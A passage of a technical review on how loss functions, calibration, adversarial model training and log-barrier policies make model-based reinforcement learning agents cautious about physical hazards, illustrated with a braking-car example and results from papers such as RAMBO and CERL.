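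Other asymmetric losses take the size of the error into account. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) predicts how long an engine will last, using a loss that NASA specified. The loss grows exponentially with the error, as $e^{\varepsilon/10}-1$ for an overestimate of $\varepsilon$ and $e^{\varepsilon/13}-1$ for an underestimate of the same size. An overestimate of 30 operating cycles gives a loss of about 19, and an underestimate of 30 cycles gives about 9.

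Designers can use such a loss only if they know which direction of error is dangerous. They know this for engine life and stopping distance, but for a drone's sideways drift, the dangerous direction depends on where the obstacles are.

### Tubes around a predicted path

*Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* (Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou, 2020) avoids this difficulty by predicting the size of the error instead of its direction. One part of the model predicts a path, and a neural network trained with the quantile loss predicts how far the real system may be from that path at each step. These distances form a tube around the path, and the planner keeps the whole tube away from obstacles. Where data are sparse, the method widens the tube using a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

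Fan and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a valid plan at the start, it will keep finding one, and the system will meet its constraints with probability $\alpha$ at each step, where $\alpha$ is the chosen quantile. The proof assumes that the network has minimized the loss and that the uncertainty estimate is reliable. Even under these assumptions, at $\alpha = 0.95$, a run of 20 independent steps would avoid violations only 36% of the time.

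Fan and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system with six state variables, using about 100 episodes of random controls as training data. The learned 95% bounds were slightly narrower than bounds calculated from the known dynamics, which they attribute to the training data rarely containing the worst sequences of noise. In a test with 10 to 400 training episodes, widening the tube for epistemic uncertainty helped most when data were scarce. They also applied the method to a simulated quadrotor drone.

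If the network is too simple, its bound may hold for 95% of the data overall but for less than 95% in some situations. For example, if 5% of the records are fast stops, a bound that covers every slow stop but no fast ones still reaches 95%.

A quantile loss makes an agent cautious only if the planner uses the cautious quantile. *Lifelong Control of Off-grid Microgrid with Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trains a dynamics model with a quantile loss, but does so because such losses have stable gradients and may generalize better, not to make the agent cautious.

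Planning with a cautious quantile at every step can also exaggerate the danger. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from step to step, the 95% margin for the sum of 25 steps is five times the one-step margin, so adding up 25 one-step margins gives a total five times too large. Fan and colleagues' tubes can reduce this problem because the network learns how the tube's width changes along a trajectory.

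### Giving rare hazards more weight

A designer can also multiply the loss on dangerous transitions by a weight $w$. This helps most when the inputs reveal the hazard. If the car's camera images show that a road is wet, a higher weight makes a small network use more of its capacity to model wet roads.

If the inputs don't show whether the hazard is present, the weight only shifts the average that the model predicts. In the braking example, a weight of 9 on slippery roads raises the squared-loss prediction from 30.3 m to 35.0 m, and a weight of 100 raises it to 39.9 m. Even then, the car would hit the wall on a slippery road at about 3 m/s. Weighting also distorts probabilities, so with a weight of 9, a model that estimates how often roads are slippery learns 50% instead of 10%. The designer can undo this by dividing the predicted odds by 9.

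*Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea of Jessica Taylor's, analyses a related way to find rare catastrophes. A learner has to choose among several decision rules, and it first tests them where catastrophes do no damage, such as in a simulation. It draws test situations from a guess about which ones are dangerous, rather than at their natural frequency, and then corrects for the oversampling. If a hazard occurs in one situation in 10,000, random testing takes 10,000 trials on average to meet it once, but if one in ten of the guessed situations contains the hazard, the average falls to ten.

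The post proves that the number of trials then depends on the quality of the guess and not on how small a risk the designers tolerate. The guess must contain a "grain of truth", meaning it gives every truly dangerous situation at least a fixed fraction of its proper weight. According to the post, such a guess may be very hard to find for every candidate. The post reports no experiments. It is about choosing decision rules, so applying its result to training a dynamics model is an inference.

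### Calibrated probabilities

Another option is to choose a loss that makes the model's probabilities accurate and leave the caution to the planner. A model is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2019) points out that likelihood and similar losses reward both calibration and sharpness. A sharp model makes confident predictions, with probabilities near 0 or 1. A better calibrated model can therefore have the same loss as a sharper one, but Malik and colleagues argue that calibration is much more important for planning.

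Their method adds a recalibration step after each round of training. The agent holds back some transitions and checks how often the real outcome fell below each level the model predicted. Suppose only 80% of outcomes fall below the model's 90% level, while 90% fall below its 97% level. The method fits a small correction function to this relationship, and the planner then uses the model's 97% level whenever it needs a 90% bound.

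In one experiment, an agent ordered perishable goods using sales data for the 100 best-selling items of a supermarket chain in Ecuador. It predicted demand with a neural network and planned five days ahead. Recalibration reduced the total of wasted goods and unmet demand from 20,506 to 16,793 units, a drop of 18% (the paper gives 14%). Waste rose from 1.0% to 2.2% of goods shipped, while shortages fell from 5.4% to 2.8%. Recalibration corrected an imbalance between waste and shortages, but it did not make the agent more cautious about both.

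Malik and colleagues also recalibrated an ensemble on three simulated control tasks. On HalfCheetah the recalibrated agent came close to the best possible reward after about 180,000 steps, half as many as the previous leading method needed. They explain that an agent with a miscalibrated 90% interval is more likely to enter a failure state, but they didn't measure safety violations.

Calibration is an average property, which limits its value for safety. Suppose a model gives each of 100 plans a 1% risk of a crash, but 99 of the plans are safe and the other always crashes. The model is calibrated, since one plan in 100 crashes as predicted. If the dangerous plan also looks fastest, the planner will choose it every time. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that average calibration does not prove that the model is calibrated on the plans a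 planner selects, and that existing studies don't establish calibration on rare hazards.

Calibration also does not carry over to new situations. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), which presents a method that aims for zero safety violations during training, calls theoretical calibration under changed conditions a "challenging open question" and uses an ensemble as a heuristic substitute. Online conformal prediction corrects error margins as new results arrive, but only after the model has made mistakes.

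### Training the model against the policy

Adversarial model training makes the model pessimistic where the data leave it free to be. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, use it for offline learning. Their method, RAMBO, trains the model to minimize

$$\lambda V^\pi - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\big[\log \hat P(s',r\mid s,a)\big],$$

where $V^\pi$ is the total reward that the current policy $\pi$ would earn in the model. The likelihood term keeps the model close to the data, and the value term pushes it towards outcomes that are bad for the policy.

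RAMBO starts with a model trained by maximum likelihood, then alternates between updating the policy to earn more reward in the model and updating the model so that the policy earns less. The likelihood term in the model's loss covers only recorded transitions, so the value term, which lowers the policy's reward, dominates elsewhere. RAMBO therefore needs no separate estimate of the model's uncertainty.

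We can calculate the effect for the car. Divide the speeds into bands with one friction estimate each, and let $p$ be the share of the data in a band. If the predicted value rises by $k$ per unit of friction and each friction measurement has noise variance $\sigma^2$, the adversarial term lowers the estimate by

$$\frac{\lambda k \sigma^2}{p}.$$

With $\lambda k\sigma^2 = 0.001$, the estimate falls by 0.002 in a band with half the data and by 0.1 in a band with 1% of it. The loss does not limit the fall in a band with no data.

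The theory behind RAMBO considers all models that are close to the maximum likelihood model on the recorded data. If the model class contains the true dynamics, then with high probability the policy's value under the worst of these models is no higher than its true value. RAMBO only approximates this worst case.

Rigter and colleagues tested RAMBO on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data, using four data sets for each of three simulated robots. An expert would score 100 on each data set, or 1,200 in total. RAMBO scored 826, compared with 773 for the best competing method and 694 for RAMBO without adversarial training. For these figures, the researchers tested three settings in the environment and used the best one for each data set. When they chose the settings from the recordings alone, RAMBO's total was 786. For some data sets, the best setting had no adversarial term.

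On a set of maze tasks, RAMBO scored 67, while the best model-free method scored 378. Rigter and colleagues suggest that model-based methods may do badly there because they are too aggressive and collide with walls. If so, training a policy to be pessimistic about reward does not guarantee that it will move carefully.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a successor to RAMBO called ROMBRL. They argue that RAMBO's alternating updates aren't guaranteed to converge and that it is often too conservative. ROMBRL treats training as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first and each of its updates takes into account how the adversarial model will respond to the new policy.

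They prove a bound on how much worse the learned policy can be than any comparison policy. The bound is at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{4\epsilon},$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the data cover the comparison policy and $\epsilon$ is the permitted KL divergence from the maximum likelihood model. With $C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.0001$, this comes to 200, although no policy can earn more than 100.

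ROMBRL did best on D4RL tasks with added noise and on three simulated tasks of controlling a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. Without the added noise, it matched the leading methods and beat RAMBO. D4RL scores measure only reward, so they don't show how often either method's policies would break a safety limit.

Chen and colleagues also explain why much online learning makes the model optimistic instead. MNM, for example, can train an optimistic model because new data correct the optimism, but an offline agent gets no new data to correct it.

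### Building caution into the policy

The alternative is to leave the model's loss unchanged and make the policy's objective cautious. As, Krause and Sukhija (2024), in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization*, do this with a method called CERL. An ensemble of networks learns the dynamics from camera images and serves as a sample of plausible models. For a safety budget $d$, the policy maximizes

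$$J(\pi) + \eta \log\Big(d - \max_i J_c(\pi, f_i)\Big),$$

where $J_c(\pi,f_i)$ is the expected safety cost under model $f_i$ and $\eta$ sets the strength of the barrier. (The paper prints a minus sign before $\eta$, which would reward the policy for approaching the limit.)

The logarithm falls without limit as the worst predicted cost approaches the budget. Each halving of the margin subtracts $0.69\eta$ from the policy's objective, whether the margin shrinks from 20 to 10 or from 2 to 1. The optimizer also takes smaller steps near the budget so that an update doesn't exceed it. The optimizer's guarantee requires a safe initial policy, smooth dynamics and unbiased gradient estimates, and the CERL paper acknowledges that these conditions are hard to verify.

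Many other methods use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty that grows while the policy exceeds its safety budget and shrinks while it stays within it. *SafeDreamer* (2023), for example, learns separate estimates of future reward and future safety cost inside a world model and adjusts the multiplier during training. The policy can exceed the budget until the multiplier has grown large enough. SafeDreamer also collects its first data with a random policy, which would be dangerous on a real machine.

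As and colleagues tested CERL on three Safety-Gym tasks, with more obstacles than usual and the same cost budget as in the ActSafe tests. They trained each method for five million steps with five random seeds. Only CERL stayed within the budget throughout training. LAMBDA, which uses a Lagrangian method, and the model-free CPO took about 1.5 million steps, or 1,500 episodes, to meet it. At the end of training, LAMBDA earned slightly more reward than CERL on one task, and both did better than CPO.

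CERL differs from LAMBDA in both its optimizer and its uncertainty estimates, so the comparison can't show how much CERL's log-barrier optimizer contributed. The researchers believe it was crucial. ActSafe, the 2025 successor, also uses a log-barrier optimizer and adds the expansion phase.

ActSafe and SOOPER also add an uncertainty penalty to the predicted safety cost, and this penalty shrinks as the agent collects data. A quantile loss instead accounts for variation between roads, so its margin remains even when data are plentiful.

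Quantiles can also guide the policy's choice of actions. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (2025) uses a quantile loss to learn the distribution of the total cost that follows each action. An agent can then avoid actions with a small chance of a very high cost, even if their average cost is low.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) corrects the safety estimate while the agent is operating. Errors in the world model can make this estimate too cautious or, more dangerously, overconfident. The method compares predictions with incoming observations to estimate the model's current error, then adjusts the estimated safety of each state accordingly. This correction can help only if the model's errors show up in the observations while the agent can still avoid failure.

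### What a loss based on reward leaves out

A value-aware loss based only on reward can leave out information the model needs for safety. Suppose the car earns reward for speed and incurs a separate safety cost for passing too close to a cyclist. The cyclist's position has no effect on the reward, so VaGraM would give it a weight of zero, and a small model could predict it arbitrarily badly without raising the loss.

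Wang and colleagues warn that a feature's irrelevance to reward "is not evidence that it is irrelevant to safety cost". They add that models that predict only what a task requires, such as MuZero's, may omit facts that matter for safety.

An obvious fix is to add a second value-aware term for the expected future safety cost $V_c$. If $V_c$ rises by 5 for each metre the car moves closer to the cyclist, VaGraM would weight errors in that distance by $5^2 = 25$. This fix is inferred from the form of the loss. None of the experiments with value-aware losses described earlier counted safety violations, so they don't show whether it works.

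If the model is trained on the combined value $V - \lambda V_c$, the effects of a prediction error on reward and safety cost can cancel. Suppose an extra 1 m/s of speed raises the reward by 10 and the safety cost by 1, and $\lambda$ is 10. The combined value then doesn't change with speed, so errors in predicting speed don't affect the loss. Using separate loss terms for $V$ and $V_c$ avoids this cancellation.

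Even a separate term can miss some hazards. While the agent is learning, its estimate of $V_c$ may be flat near hazards it has never met, just as the reward value can be flat near a wall. Rare hazards also have little effect on an expected cost. If a collision has a cost of 1 but happens only once in 10,000 encounters, the slope of $V_c$ may be tiny. An additional loss for predicting the state would preserve some information that neither value uses, although a small model would still have to leave some details out.

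Wang and colleagues suggest testing whether a model's errors change a safety-relevant decision. For the car on a road that follows model B, constant friction estimates of 0.69 and 0.61 predict stopping distances from 20 m/s of 29.6 m and 33.5 m. Both estimates predict that the car can stop before a wall 100 m away, but if the wall is 31 m away, only the 0.69 estimate does. The test needs a trustworthy reference model, so it is more useful in a simulator than on an unfamiliar road.

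### Hazards that the data do not contain

Weighting the loss cannot help with a hazard that the agent has never recorded, because there are no examples to weight. If one road in 1,000 is icy and the car has driven on 1,000 randomly chosen roads, there is a 37% chance that its data contain no ice. After 3,000 roads the chance is still 5%. Without ice in the data, a model trained with the quantile loss has no long stops to learn from, and the held-out data for recalibration contain none either.

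Adversarial training affects predictions outside the data, but it does not distinguish harmless gaps in the data from dangerous ones. It also relies on the value estimate being lower for bad outcomes. If the estimate doesn't fall when the car hits something, the adversarial term won't push the model to predict collisions. Rigter and colleagues train the model to lower expected reward. Training it to raise the predicted safety cost instead would suit a constrained problem better, but they did not test this.

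Information about unseen hazards has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical limit on friction or a simulator with icy roads. The designers can then use the loss to keep the model's predictions consistent with that information.

### How a pessimistic model affects later learning

Deliberately biasing the model does less harm offline, where the data are fixed, than online, where the model influences which data are collected next. An overly pessimistic model can keep the agent away from the data that would correct it. Adversarial training would also push every member of an ensemble towards bad outcomes. Their predictions might then agree where the agent has no data, so disagreement would no longer reveal those gaps. This point about ensembles is an inference, since RAMBO does not use disagreement to explore.

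Introducing the pessimism gradually may help. In a toy problem with a single action, RAMBO, which does this, earned 1.49 on average. COMBO, which is pessimistic from the start, earned 1.41 and sometimes settled on a mediocre action. But this problem was also offline. For online exploration, Rigter and colleagues describe an earlier method that learns an optimistic and a pessimistic model. An agent could use the optimistic model to find informative experiments and the pessimistic one to check whether they are safe.

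A biased model also complicates model selection. In the braking example, predicting 40.8 m gives ten times the mean squared error of predicting 30.3 m, so ordinary validation would rule out the only safe prediction. Validation with the quantile loss would lead to the right choice, but only for the level of risk that $\tau$ represents. If the designers later want more or less caution, they have to train and select again.

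The bias can also hide real changes. Suppose the brakes wear out and the car's stopping distance on dry roads rises from 29.2 m to 35 m. A model that predicts 40.8 m would not reveal the problem, because every dry stop is still shorter than predicted. But on a slippery road, the same brakes might now need 49 m. Fan and colleagues point out that a network can take the quantile level as an input. The car could then use the 95% quantile to decide when to brake and the median, 29.2 m, to detect brake wear.
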